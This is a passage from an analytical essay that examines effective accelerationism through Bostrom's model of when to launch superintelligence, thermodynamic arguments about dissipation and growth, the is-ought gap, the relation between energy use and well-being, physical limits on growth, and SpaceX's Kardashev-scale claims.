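That startling number comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. An average also doesn't show how the years are distributed. Hardly anyone would say a machine was good for humanity if it killed 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, but it would pass the same test, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42.

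The choice between launching now and never launching is only Bostrom's starting point. In his next model, safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying, and the best time to wait is

t = (1 / r) × ln[p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, m₀ and m₁, are 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the model recommends launching at once. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online gives these waiting times, among others:

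| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and research makes AI safer at a moderate pace. If research works very slowly, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and if it works very fast, a short wait is enough.

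Some of the results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, which makes centuries of extra life count for less, it is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again, and if people value each additional year a little less than the one before, the best wait becomes 4.4 years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

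He puts more weight on the general point that researchers will probably learn most about the safety of a superintelligent system when they have one to study and have not yet released it. So he suggests moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His proposal is faster than many people worried about AI would like, but it isn't e/acc either, since the pause comes exactly when the technology is ready to use.

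The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Readers on LessWrong objected that existing people care about more than their own remaining years, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. One reader complained that the case for gambling on AI follows trivially from assuming that only the present generation counts and that only AI can make it nearly immortal. Another asked why the paper had not given more attention to medicine that slows ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress on such medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer.

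He also told them that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one component of a more complicated morality and wanted to know what it implies. According to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, when the journalist Steven Levy put it to him that extinction would also mean no more births, he said that he had "obviously been very concerned with that" but was asking a different question in this paper. He has not withdrawn his 2003 argument. An accelerationist can cite the new paper only by basing the case on the interests of people now alive, which the Kardashev scale does not measure.

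Even without that restriction, some risk may be worth taking. Binder's 2021 model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the danger of launching AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. He also found it worrying that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

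### Why Bostrom wants superintelligence built

Bostrom worried about a permanent halt before e/acc existed. In 2015, a year after *Superintelligence* made him famous for his warnings, he told IBTimes UK it would be a "great tragedy" if nobody ever developed human-level AI. He repeated the point to UnHerd in November 2023, saying all paths to "really great futures" eventually lead through superintelligence.

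By then Bostrom had started to fear that the public would overreact. He imagined AI becoming so stigmatized that nobody could say anything good about it, leading to a "permafrost" in which it was never built. He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year before. He still thought people should worry slightly more than they did, and *Bostrom Goes Unheard* points out that most of the interview was about existential risk, though some accelerationists might take his remarks for a conversion.

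He also had a safety reason for not waiting too long. Synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology might each destroy humanity. If they come first, humanity has to survive both and then AI. If AI comes first and goes well, it could help with the other two. Suppose each technology carries a 10% risk when humanity faces it without help. Facing all three in turn leaves a 73% chance of survival (0.9³), and facing AI alone leaves 90%. The advantage shrinks if arriving early makes AI riskier, and in this example it disappears once the risk from AI reaches 27%.

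In 2026 he described how a temporary ban might become permanent. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again. He thought this most likely under a single authority with no rivals, which is close to the world government Verdon fears.

### One expansionist goal, or two?

Émile Torres, the philosopher who wrote the Truthdig comparison, would place the two movements about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across. Both want a huge population spread among the stars, and neither insists that this population be biological. Ord even adds a fourth type to the Kardashev scale, a civilization that controls 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. Torres thinks the movements differ mainly over how likely an AI disaster is.

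People on the cautious side have said much the same. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI. Someone who objects to colonizing the galaxy will see little reason to prefer either side.

But if the goals were the same, the calculation in "Astronomical Waste" would apply to both movements, and a modest disagreement about the odds could not explain why longtermists want to slow down and e/acc wants to speed up. Torres does mention a difference in goals. E/acc wants to maximize energy use, while longtermists want to maximize value, which Torres suggests might mean total pleasure. Bostrom had a broader idea of value in mind in 2003. Torres adds that capturing more energy might be the best way to create more value, which may well be true if the people who use the energy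 are living good lives.

If AI replaced humanity and filled the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, civilization would still be growing, but Bostrom would count this as an existential catastrophe. e/acc's founders probably would too, because they want consciousness to spread. Torres has a point about this case, though the founders' concern for consciousness also means that they do not judge a civilization by its energy use alone.

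If the machines were conscious and miserable but captured just as much energy, a longtermist would say the future had gone terribly wrong and would wish the civilization smaller. Verdon, who treats pain as only a noisy signal of how likely something is to persist, would have to call the civilization a success as long as it kept growing. The two could agree on every forecast about AI and still give different odds of an existential catastrophe, because they would count different events as catastrophes.

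## Whether physics favours growth, and whether that would make growth good

Verdon would have to call those miserable machines a success because he takes his standard from physics, which does not account for misery. The standard goes back to a claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Jezos and bayeslord attribute this to the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". Physicists have no single theorem by that name, but it combines real results on which England built his hypothesis.

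### The Crooks relation

A film of a cup smashing on the floor looks absurd in reverse, although every atom in it would still be obeying Newton's laws. The Crooks relation measures how improbable the reversed film is. In 1999 Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, proved it for systems that exchange heat with surroundings at a constant temperature while something outside does work on them. One of his examples is a gas in a cylinder. Someone pushes the piston in at a steady speed, and total entropy usually rises, by an amount that varies from one push to the next. The reverse process starts with the compressed gas and pulls the piston out at the same speed. The relation is

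P_F(+ω) / P_R(−ω) = e^ω

P_F(+ω) is the probability that the forward process produces an amount of entropy ω, and P_R(−ω) is the probability that the reverse process lowers entropy by the same amount. In natural units, the forward event is 2.7 times as probable as the reverse when ω is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable when ω is 10. Everyday events produce far more entropy. A billiard ball that loses one joule to friction at room temperature produces about 2.4 × 10²⁰ units, so nobody ever sees the cloth return the energy to the ball.

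The physicist Christopher Jarzynski had published a related result two years earlier. It lets experimenters calculate the free-energy difference between two equilibrium states by repeatedly measuring the work done in driving a system from one to the other, even if the process takes the system far from equilibrium. Crooks showed that this result follows from his own relation. In 2005 experimenters confirmed the Crooks relation by using laser light to pull open a single RNA hairpin and then letting it refold, as *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (2025) recounts.

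The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older and applies only near equilibrium. It relates the friction on a pollen grain in water to the random jostling of the grain by water molecules. According to *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, it follows from the newer theorems in the limit where entropy production goes to zero.

None of these results ranks possible futures, which is a more serious problem than the muddled name. Crooks compared a process with its reverse. His relation can show that a forest fire is far more likely than the same fire in reverse, but not whether a forest will burn or keep growing.

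### The minimum cost of a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. Suppose a replicator makes copies at a rate g, and each new copy falls back into its raw materials at a rate d. The ratio g / d then measures how hard the copying is to undo. England derived a lower limit on the total entropy produced per copy:

Δs ≥ ln(g / d)

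A replicator that copies itself faster, or whose copies last longer, has to produce at least this much more entropy each time.

England's main example is an RNA molecule that chemists had bred to double its numbers in about an hour. The molecule takes around four years to fall apart in water, so g / d is about 35,000 and its logarithm is 10.5. He put the minimum heat at 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction gives off roughly 10. DNA would last some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. That is more than the same reaction could supply, so DNA could not copy itself this way as fast as RNA does.

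England's bound is the minimum heat a replicator must give off to copy itself, and giving off more does not by itself produce growth. Similarly, a flight from London to New York needs a certain amount of fuel, but burning that much in a bonfire does not move a plane. England did note that of two equally durable and equally organized replicators, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. He also noted that a replicator can grow with less heat by being simpler or by wearing out sooner, and that this might be a winning strategy. That is awkward for Verdon, who wants civilization both to grow fast and to last.

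An earlier draft, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium growing at full speed gives off less than three times the minimum heat that physics requires. If that is right, one of the most successful replicators on Earth wastes fairly little energy.

Even the minimum dissipation is in dispute. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no replicator can have both of the rates England assumed. In the simplest case, a molecule X uses raw material A to make a second X. In the exact reverse, one copy helps take another apart, so two copies must meet. The rate of the reverse reaction therefore rises with the square of the population, not in proportion to it, as England's fixed per-copy rate d implies.

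Real replicators mostly decay in other ways, as when RNA reacts with water or a bacterium dies. Those processes have no general thermodynamic connection with copying. When Kolchinsky used the rate at which *E. coli* die, about one in 2,000 per generation, the minimum fell to 7.6 units of entropy. A cell produces more than that by splitting one molecule of ATP, its basic fuel. England's estimate of the bacterium's actual entropy production is some 50 billion times that minimum, so the limit hardly constrains the bacterium.

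Kolchinsky disputes the use of the link between entropy and irreversibility to set a limit on growth. He does not question the link itself, which *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived from different assumptions.

### When dissipation favours an outcome

To compare different futures, e/acc needs England's second idea, dissipative adaptation. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, considered matter that an outside force keeps driving, and asked whether it is more likely to end up in arrangement A or arrangement B. In simplified notation, their answer is

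ln [p(A) / p(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln r + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B, and the symbols mean the following:

- Ω is the number of microscopic ways of being in an arrangement, so disorderly outcomes have an advantage.
- r is the chance of going back to the start. A higher r makes an outcome more likely, because a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions.
- Ψ is the average amount of heat, in units of entropy, that the matter gives off on the way to the outcome.
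- Φ reflects how much that heat varies from one history to another, and it counts against the outcome.

If A and B have the same Ω, r and Φ, each extra unit of Ψ multiplies the odds of A by e. This is the best basis for the founders' claim that the universe "exponentially favors" whatever captures more free energy. But the other terms are in the same exponent and can be just as large. Perunov and colleagues say explicitly that they do not predict a likely outcome from maximizing Ψ alone.

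To isolate the effect of Ψ, they modelled a particle that can hop left or right over an energy barrier. They made the left barrier rise and fall, and adjusted the energy of the left-hand state so that the chance of hopping back was the same on both sides, an adjustment they call "a contrivance". If the barriers start at ten times the thermal energy, the particle is up to e⁵ (about 150) times as likely to hop left as right. Only the hops to the left give off heat.

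Ψ also covers only the heat released on the way to an outcome, not the heat released afterwards. A singer can shatter a wine glass by holding the note at which it resonates. The glass absorbs a lot of energy just before it breaks, but the shards absorb hardly any. The shards are still an arrangement with a history of strong absorption, and the ruins of a civilization might be one too.

### Simulations, robots and planets

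Computer simulations have given the hypothesis some support. In 2017 Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a random network of chemical reactions, which tended to settle into rare mixtures finely tuned to the energy source. The same year Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that formed structures resonating with a regular push. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) counts both results as corroboration. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) reports a similar result for a small quantum system, which was most likely to be in the state that had absorbed the most work along the way.

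An experiment that England helped with led to a different principle. Pavel Chvykov and colleagues reported in 2021 that small robots with flapping arms, confined in a ring, spent most of their time in orderly patterns of movement. The patterns were predicted by "low rattling", meaning that the robots' own motion did little to disrupt them, and high energy use was not the deciding factor. Physicists are still studying dissipative adaptation, as in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026), but all of these systems are far simpler than a cell, let alone an economy.

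*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay posted on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation and examines what it can predict on a larger scale. Sunlight that falls on a patch of soil turns into heat whether or not a tree is growing there, so the tree makes little difference to the total. Mercury, which is smaller than Earth but closer to the Sun, receives roughly as much sunlight and has no life. The difference between the planets depends on chemical details that nobody can calculate for a whole world. The theory also assumes an outside source of work, and the universe as a whole has no known source of this kind, so the theory does not cover the founders' "will of the universe".

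England has been cautious about his own idea. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a 2015 article in which England wrote that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true", partly because reality is more complicated than his account. He does not seem to have commented publicly on e/acc. In his 2020 book *Every Life Is on Fire*, he discusses the physics alongside passages from the Hebrew Bible and treats them as different ways of talking about life.

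### Growing fitter while dying out

The founders' case against central control relies on Fisher's theorem, which they take to mean that a varied population keeps getting fitter. But as the geneticist George Price argued in 1972, the theorem covers only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes directly, with the environment held fixed. Fisher thought that the environment tends to get worse, partly because competitors are improving too, and that this cancels much of the gain. A species could therefore satisfy the theorem without getting any better at surviving.

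Even in a constant environment, rising fitness does not guarantee survival. Suppose half of a population belongs to a type that shrinks by 1% a year and half to a type that shrinks by 5%. Over a century, the average growth rate improves from −3% to about −1.1% because the worse type almost disappears, but the population falls by 81%. After a thousand years, only about two in every 100,000 are left. Variety would have saved this population only if it had included a type that could grow.

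Selection can also favour whatever destroys the population. In an unregulated fishery, boats with bigger nets take a growing share of the catch, and the fleet may be at its most efficient in the year the fish run out. Fitness in Fisher's sense measures success against rivals, so it is a poor predictor of whether the whole population will survive.

### Entropy, free energy or persistence

Even if physics did favour growth, one would still need to know what is supposed to grow, and the founders name several things. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, life turns free energy into "more entropy", civilizations convert it to "utility", and the purpose of leaving the solar system is to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence".

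If the aim is to produce entropy, humans are not especially good at it. At a given temperature, entropy production is proportional to the heat given off, so power per kilogram is a rough way to compare things by size:

| Object | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| A resting human | 1.4 |
| Firewood that burns up in an hour | about 4,000 |
| *E. coli* at full speed (dry matter) | about 4,000 |

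The first figure is the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, divided by its mass, 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. The second assumes a person who gives off 100 watts and weighs 70 kilograms, and the last is calculated from figures in England's 2012 draft. Per gram, a person gives off 7,000 times as much heat as the Sun, which may be why comparisons of this kind appeal to people who think the universe is progressing toward something. But a wood fire gives off about 3,000 times as much heat per gram as a person, and the Sun gives off far more in total than either.

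*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that black holes hold vastly more entropy than all the stars, and that throwing a mass of nutrients into one would produce much more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them. If the goal were to maximize entropy, we should therefore look for a way to drop the biosphere into a black hole.

Captured free energy fits e/acc better, because a fire doesn't keep any of its energy for later use. But capturing energy and producing entropy are different. A coal seam can hold the energy of ancient sunlight for 300 million years, and most of the entropy comes when someone burns the coal. A civilization that filled enormous batteries and never used them would capture a lot of free energy while producing relatively little entropy.

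Persistence, the goal Verdon named in his interview with Hsu, gives a third ranking. A diamond can last for billions of years without using any power. Verdon can reasonably answer that he means the persistence of things that predict their surroundings, which need power to run. But that answer makes energy a means of keeping minds going, and England's equations have no term for minds.

### From "is" to "ought"

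In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then start saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. The argument that people should promote growth because the universe favours it has the same gap. It needs a further premise, such as "people should promote whatever the universe favours".

Hardly anyone accepts that premise in other cases. For most of history, nearly half of all children died before growing up. That was a very strong natural tendency, and people were right to fight it with vaccines and clean water. The biologist T. H. Huxley said in 1893 that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it. He was arguing against people who drew their morals from Darwin, but his point applies equally to morals drawn from thermodynamics.

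Some philosophers reject Hume's gap, or at least think it is narrower than it looks. Philippa Foot argued that facts about a kind of living thing determine what is good for it, so deep roots are good in an oak. Her standards come from the life of a particular species, and for humans they would include friendship and keeping promises. An accelerationist might hope to extend her argument to civilization, but these standards offer no obvious support for replacing humans with something else.

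Another reply is that people who value growth will outcompete those who don't, so growth will be the value that survives. Verdon's remarks about people getting "faded out" suggest something like this. Even if he is right, he has only predicted which values will be common. A value can become common without being good, just as a gang that murders its rivals may end up running a city without being right.

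The most promising reply starts from something people already want. Someone who wants conscious life to last has good reason to care about energy, since brains and computers stop without it. Physics can then help work out how much energy is needed and where to get it. This reply is consistent with Hume's gap, but it no longer supports the claim that growth is good whatever anyone wants. It also allows people to want other things, including their own survival.

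### Helping the inevitable

Even if thermodynamics guarantees growth, people could still have a reason to join a movement to promote it, because something can be bound to happen and still happen only if people work for it. Marxists faced the same question about revolution in the 1890s, when the German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler objected that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon. Georgi Plekhanov, a Russian Marxist, replied that human action is one of the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse.

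Verdon could say the same about growth, and that would answer the charge of absurdity. But his opponents could use Plekhanov's reply just as well. A regulator who shuts down a data centre obeys the same laws of thermodynamics as an engineer who builds one. Unless those laws let us predict which of them will win, they give us no reason to support either one.

In practice Verdon treats the future as open. He argues that optimism makes a good future more likely, because people who believe in one will work to build it, while people who expect disaster may give up or bring it about. This is true in some cases, since a start-up will probably fail if its founders expect it to, and a bank can collapse because its customers think it is about to.

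Belief has less influence where the outcome depends on facts it doesn't change. A pilot's confidence may help her land in a storm, but it doesn't give her more fuel, and it could make her less likely to check how much she has. The safety of an AI system seems to depend both on what people believe and on facts their beliefs don't change. Optimism may attract talented people to safety work, but it may also persuade them that the work is unnecessary. And if beliefs do shape the future, someone who wants AI to develop slowly can promote that belief too, so Verdon still has to show that his future is the better one.

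He could argue more modestly that going along with a natural tendency takes less effort than resisting it. That is useful advice for anyone who already wants the result, but they should still find out whether the tendency could also lead to disaster.

### Ostwald's energetic imperative

Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, based his ethics on thermodynamics long before e/acc did. He believed that everything, including the mind, consisted of transformations of energy. His 1912 book of essays, *Der energetische Imperativ*, was named after a rule that he meant to stand beside Kant's categorical imperative: waste no energy, but make use of it.

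Ostwald started from the second law of thermodynamics. Nobody can reuse free energy once it has turned into waste heat, so he thought people should get as much as possible out of every unit. He condemned war as a waste of energy and campaigned for an international language and standard paper sizes because he thought they would save effort. He also gave a formula for happiness, E² − W², where E is the energy a person spends willingly and W is the energy spent unwillingly.

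Ludwig Boltzmann and Max Planck objected to Ostwald's physics in the 1890s, arguing that energy alone could not explain why heat flows in one direction. Ostwald had long doubted that atoms existed, but he accepted them around 1909.

The sociologist Max Weber attacked the ethics that year. He accused Ostwald of presenting his own ideals as findings of natural science. He also thought energy was a bad measure of economic progress. A power loom may use more energy than a hand-weaver to make the same cloth, but it outcompetes the weaver because its cloth costs less. Ostwald's later conduct suggests that his principle did little to constrain him. In October 1914, after years of calling war wasteful, he signed a manifesto by 93 German intellectuals defending their country's part in the First World War.

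Ostwald would have approved of the half of Verdon's formula for total intelligence that involves getting more intelligence from each watt. The other half, using as many watts as possible, is close to the opposite of what he preached. He used the second law of thermodynamics to argue for saving energy, while e/acc's founders use thermodynamics to argue for consuming ever more of it.

Weber's complaint applies to the founders when they appeal to the will of the universe. It is much weaker against the plainer version Verdon gave Fridman, because there he presents the ideal as his own.

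## Whether energy use measures how well a civilization is doing

People who openly choose growth as an ideal still need a way to tell whether a civilization is living up to it. Verdon uses the amount of energy the civilization captures. Unlike GDP, this can be calculated without prices, and unlike happiness surveys, it doesn't require people who can answer questions, so the same measure works for humans, AI systems and aliens. Astronomers can also look for signs of high energy use from far away. In 2015 Roger Griffith and other astronomers searched about 100,000 galaxies for the infrared glow of waste heat, and found none in which a civilization was clearly using most of the starlight.

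Energy use can be measured objectively, but people have to decide what to count. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) divides the flow of energy by mass because he wanted one measure of complexity to cover everything "from microbes to minds", whereas the Kardashev scale uses the total. Energy statistics include the sunlight that a solar panel turns into electricity but usually leave out the sunlight that grows wheat, although people could more easily live without the electricity than without the wheat.

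### Where the gains level off

Countries that use more energy per person tend to have more of what nearly everyone wants, including higher incomes and longer lives. The average American uses about ten times as much energy as the average Indian, has roughly eight times the income after adjusting for prices, and lives about seven years longer. But the average Japanese person uses about half as much energy as the average American and lives more than five years longer.

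Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, examined the best results any country achieved at each level of energy use. Eight of their nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and access to basic sanitation, improved steeply at first and then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year (75 gigajoules a year is a steady supply of about 2,400 watts). Bloomberg's *World Doesn’t Need More Energy to End Poverty, Study Says* puts the world average at 79 gigajoules, and Cool Coalition (2022) puts the American average at 284.

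Because the study used the best performers, it shows what is possible at 75 gigajoules rather than what a typical country achieves. National figures also leave out the energy that other countries use to make a country's imports. But changes over time support the study's finding. According to Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use increase life expectancy?*, dozens of countries in Africa, Asia and South America have made notable gains in life expectancy since 1980 with very modest increases in energy use per person. Life expectancy also rose in Europe and the United States, though by less, while energy use per person held steady or fell in many countries.

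These results cover only a small part of the growth in energy use that e/acc has in mind. If all 8.2 billion people each used 75 gigajoules a year, humanity would need slightly less power than it uses now and would score 0.73 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale. If everyone used as much as Americans do, the score would be 0.79. Reaching 1.0 would take about 1.2 million watts per person, roughly 500 times the level at which the gains flatten.

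An accelerationist can reply that life expectancy levels off because medicine has no more treatments to offer, and that new ones might give people a reason to use more energy. This is possible, but vaccines and oral rehydration salts have saved many millions of lives while using very little energy, so the next great medical advance might barely change a civilization's rating on the Kardashev scale.

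### When a better civilization scores lower

A modern LED bulb gives as much light as an old 60-watt bulb for about 9 watts. If everyone switched and changed nothing else, people would have just as much light and be slightly richer, but civilization would move down the Kardashev scale. Under Verdon's formula for total intelligence, if his company, Extropic, achieved its 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency and total power use fell to a hundredth of its current level, civilization would have 100 times as much intelligence but a Kardashev score 0.2 lower.

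The usual answer is that people don't use less energy when efficiency improves. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using for more things. Lighting followed the same pattern. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that Britons used about 6,500 times as much artificial light per person in 2000 as in 1800. Rich countries with flat or falling energy use are evidence that this doesn't always happen. Even where it does, Jevons's point is a prediction about behaviour, and it gives no reason to think that a society would be worse off if it did use less energy as efficiency improved.

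A measure also becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target, a problem usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Soviet planners set targets for chandelier factories in tonnes, and Nikita Khrushchev complained that the factories kept making heavier chandeliers. A government that wanted to climb the Kardashev scale could similarly raise its energy use by subsidizing Bitcoin mining. The Bitcoin network adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles so that miners find a new block about every ten minutes, however much computing power they use. Doubling that power makes the network harder to attack but doesn't produce more bitcoins.

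A civilization can also use the same amount of energy well or badly. American energy use rose by about 30% between 1940 and 1945, largely to fight World War II. The war may have been worth fighting, but the factories would have needed just as much power to arm the other side. A civilization could use the whole output of its star for weapons, or for machines that feel nothing, and still be Type II.

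A fall in energy use can still be a useful warning sign. Russia's energy use fell by roughly a third between 1990 and 1998, and male life expectancy there dropped by about six years between 1990 and 1994. A rapid fall is a reason to worry, but whether a society should try to use more energy again depends on whether the fall came from a crisis or a deliberate reduction.

### Growing at 2% a year

According to Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, the world's energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. If it grows at a rate g from its present level P₀, the time it takes to reach a higher level P is

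t = ln(P / P₀) / ln(1 + g)

If humanity's energy use grew 2% a year from today's 2 × 10¹³ watts, it would reach Sagan's Type I level of 10¹⁶ watts in about 310 years and his Type II level of 10²⁶ watts in about 1,480 years.

The physicist Tom Murphy did a similar calculation in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math, to persuade readers that growth in energy use has to stop. He assumed growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. After 275 years, people would have to cover every square metre of land with solar panels that are 20% efficient. Those panels would produce about 7 × 10¹⁵ watts, short of Sagan's Type I.

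Fusion would get around the shortage of sunlight but not the heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the energy of a moving car, which warms the air, the brakes and the road. Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. Since radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a rough estimate of the new surface temperature is

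T = T₀ × (1 + P / S)^(1/4)

T₀ is the present average of 288 kelvin (15°C), P is the power people release from sources other than sunlight, and S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If all the growth came from fusion on the ground, the result at 2% a year would be:

| Years from now | Power in watts | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.01°C |
| 200 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.6°C |
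| 300 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 4°C |
| 400 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 28°C |
| 470 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 85°C (the oceans boil) |

The formula ignores feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, which would make the warming worse. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) puts the current effect of waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from greenhouse gases. But it calculates that if energy use grew by 1% a year, Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. This supports Murphy's conclusion at less than half his growth rate.

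Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could bring Earth to the boiling point much sooner. Data centres' power demand has recently grown by about 15% a year, and at that rate they estimate Earth would reach the boiling point in 67 years. DSHR's Blog's *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before the oceans boiled. But the 67-year estimate applies data centres' growth rate to all human energy use. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity and well under 1% of its energy, and starting from their own consumption adds about 40 years. It is also hard to believe that any industry could grow by 15% a year for a century. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of whether AI could greatly speed up economic growth, accepts that physical limits must eventually stop growth but considers them too distant to matter this century.

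Murphy called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and thought energy growth would probably slow as the population stabilized, but he wanted to show where the trend leads if it continues. An accelerationist can accept every step of his argument and conclude that growth has to move off the planet, where the Sun's output is two billion times what reaches Earth and uninhabited machines can radiate away the waste heat. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in that conclusion.

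Expanding into space only postpones the end of exponential growth. A civilization that spreads through the stars in all directions can't expand faster than light. To keep its energy use growing by 2% a year, its radius has to grow at a third of that rate, and once the radius reaches about 150 light-years, it would have to expand at the speed of light. According to Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, this happens in about 2,100 years. After another thousand years of expansion at the speed of light, its energy use would be growing by less than 0.3% a year.

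### SpaceX and the Type II civilization

SpaceX is the most prominent user of the Kardashev scale in 2026. When it bought xAI in February, Musk wrote a memo about putting data centres in orbit. Universe Today quotes his claim that a million data-centre satellites would be "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX made the same claim to American regulators when it applied to launch them.

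In May SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. Bryce (2026), in *SpaceX's $2 Trillion Gas-Fired IPO*, found three mentions of the Kardashev scale in the prospectus. One describes a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" that will eventually propel humanity to "Kardashev Type II status". Prospectuses often contain grand language, but SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, can carry out his ideas over other investors' objections. He will be able to decide matters that need shareholder approval, including the election of most of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

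SpaceX's *STARMIND* page lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts per satellite. A million satellites would use 120 gigawatts, only about 0.6% of humanity's present power, and would raise its Kardashev score by less than 0.0003. The memo's longer-term plans are far larger. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space based data centers* reports that Musk hopes to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year and eventually a terawatt. According to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal*, factories on the Moon might deploy as much as 1,000 terawatts a year. At that constant rate, matching the Sun's output would take about 400 billion years, roughly 30 times the age of the universe. If the factories doubled their output every ten years, it would take only about 350 years, so the plan depends on factories that can build more factories.

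On its STARMIND page, SpaceX cites the difficulty of finding enough electricity on the ground, not waste heat on Earth, as its reason for moving computing to space now. It promises thousands of satellites, starting as soon as late 2027. Computing is a sensible industry to move first, because the satellites only have to send back data and can leave the heat in space. The page advertises cheap computing for people on Earth and doesn't mention Kardashev.

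The prospectus also warns that orbital computing and lunar industry rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable. Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* treats this as an admission. The warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX believes, because securities law requires companies to list such risks and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits.

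Musk's reasons differ from Verdon's. Phillips (2026) reports in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents* that the filing describes staying only on Earth as an existential risk with a probability of one. That is almost certainly true over billions of years, since the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but it gives little reason to hurry. In the February memo, which Fortune (2026) quotes, Musk said he wanted to make a "sentient sun" and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". In both documents energy is a means to survival or consciousness, so a Type II civilization that had lost both would have failed by Musk's own account.

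### A million years of level energy use

Suppose the population stays at 10 billion for a million years, with each person using 75 gigajoules of energy a year. People are healthy by today's standards, live for 80 years on average, and like their lives. About 125 trillion people would get to live in this society, roughly a thousand times as many as have lived so far. By e/acc's measure it would still be a failure, because its Kardashev score would stay at 0.74 throughout. A civilization at Sagan's Type II level would capture as much energy in about eight seconds as this one did in its whole history.

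The best defence of that verdict is that comfortable people are poor judges of what they are missing. If everyone in 1800 had decided that they used enough energy and never used more, many might have been content, but nearly half of their children would have gone on dying, and nobody could have known that they were giving up antibiotics or air travel. The level of energy use at which well-being flattens today depends on today's technology, so people who stop there for a million years may be giving up things as valuable as antibiotics, with no way of knowing it.

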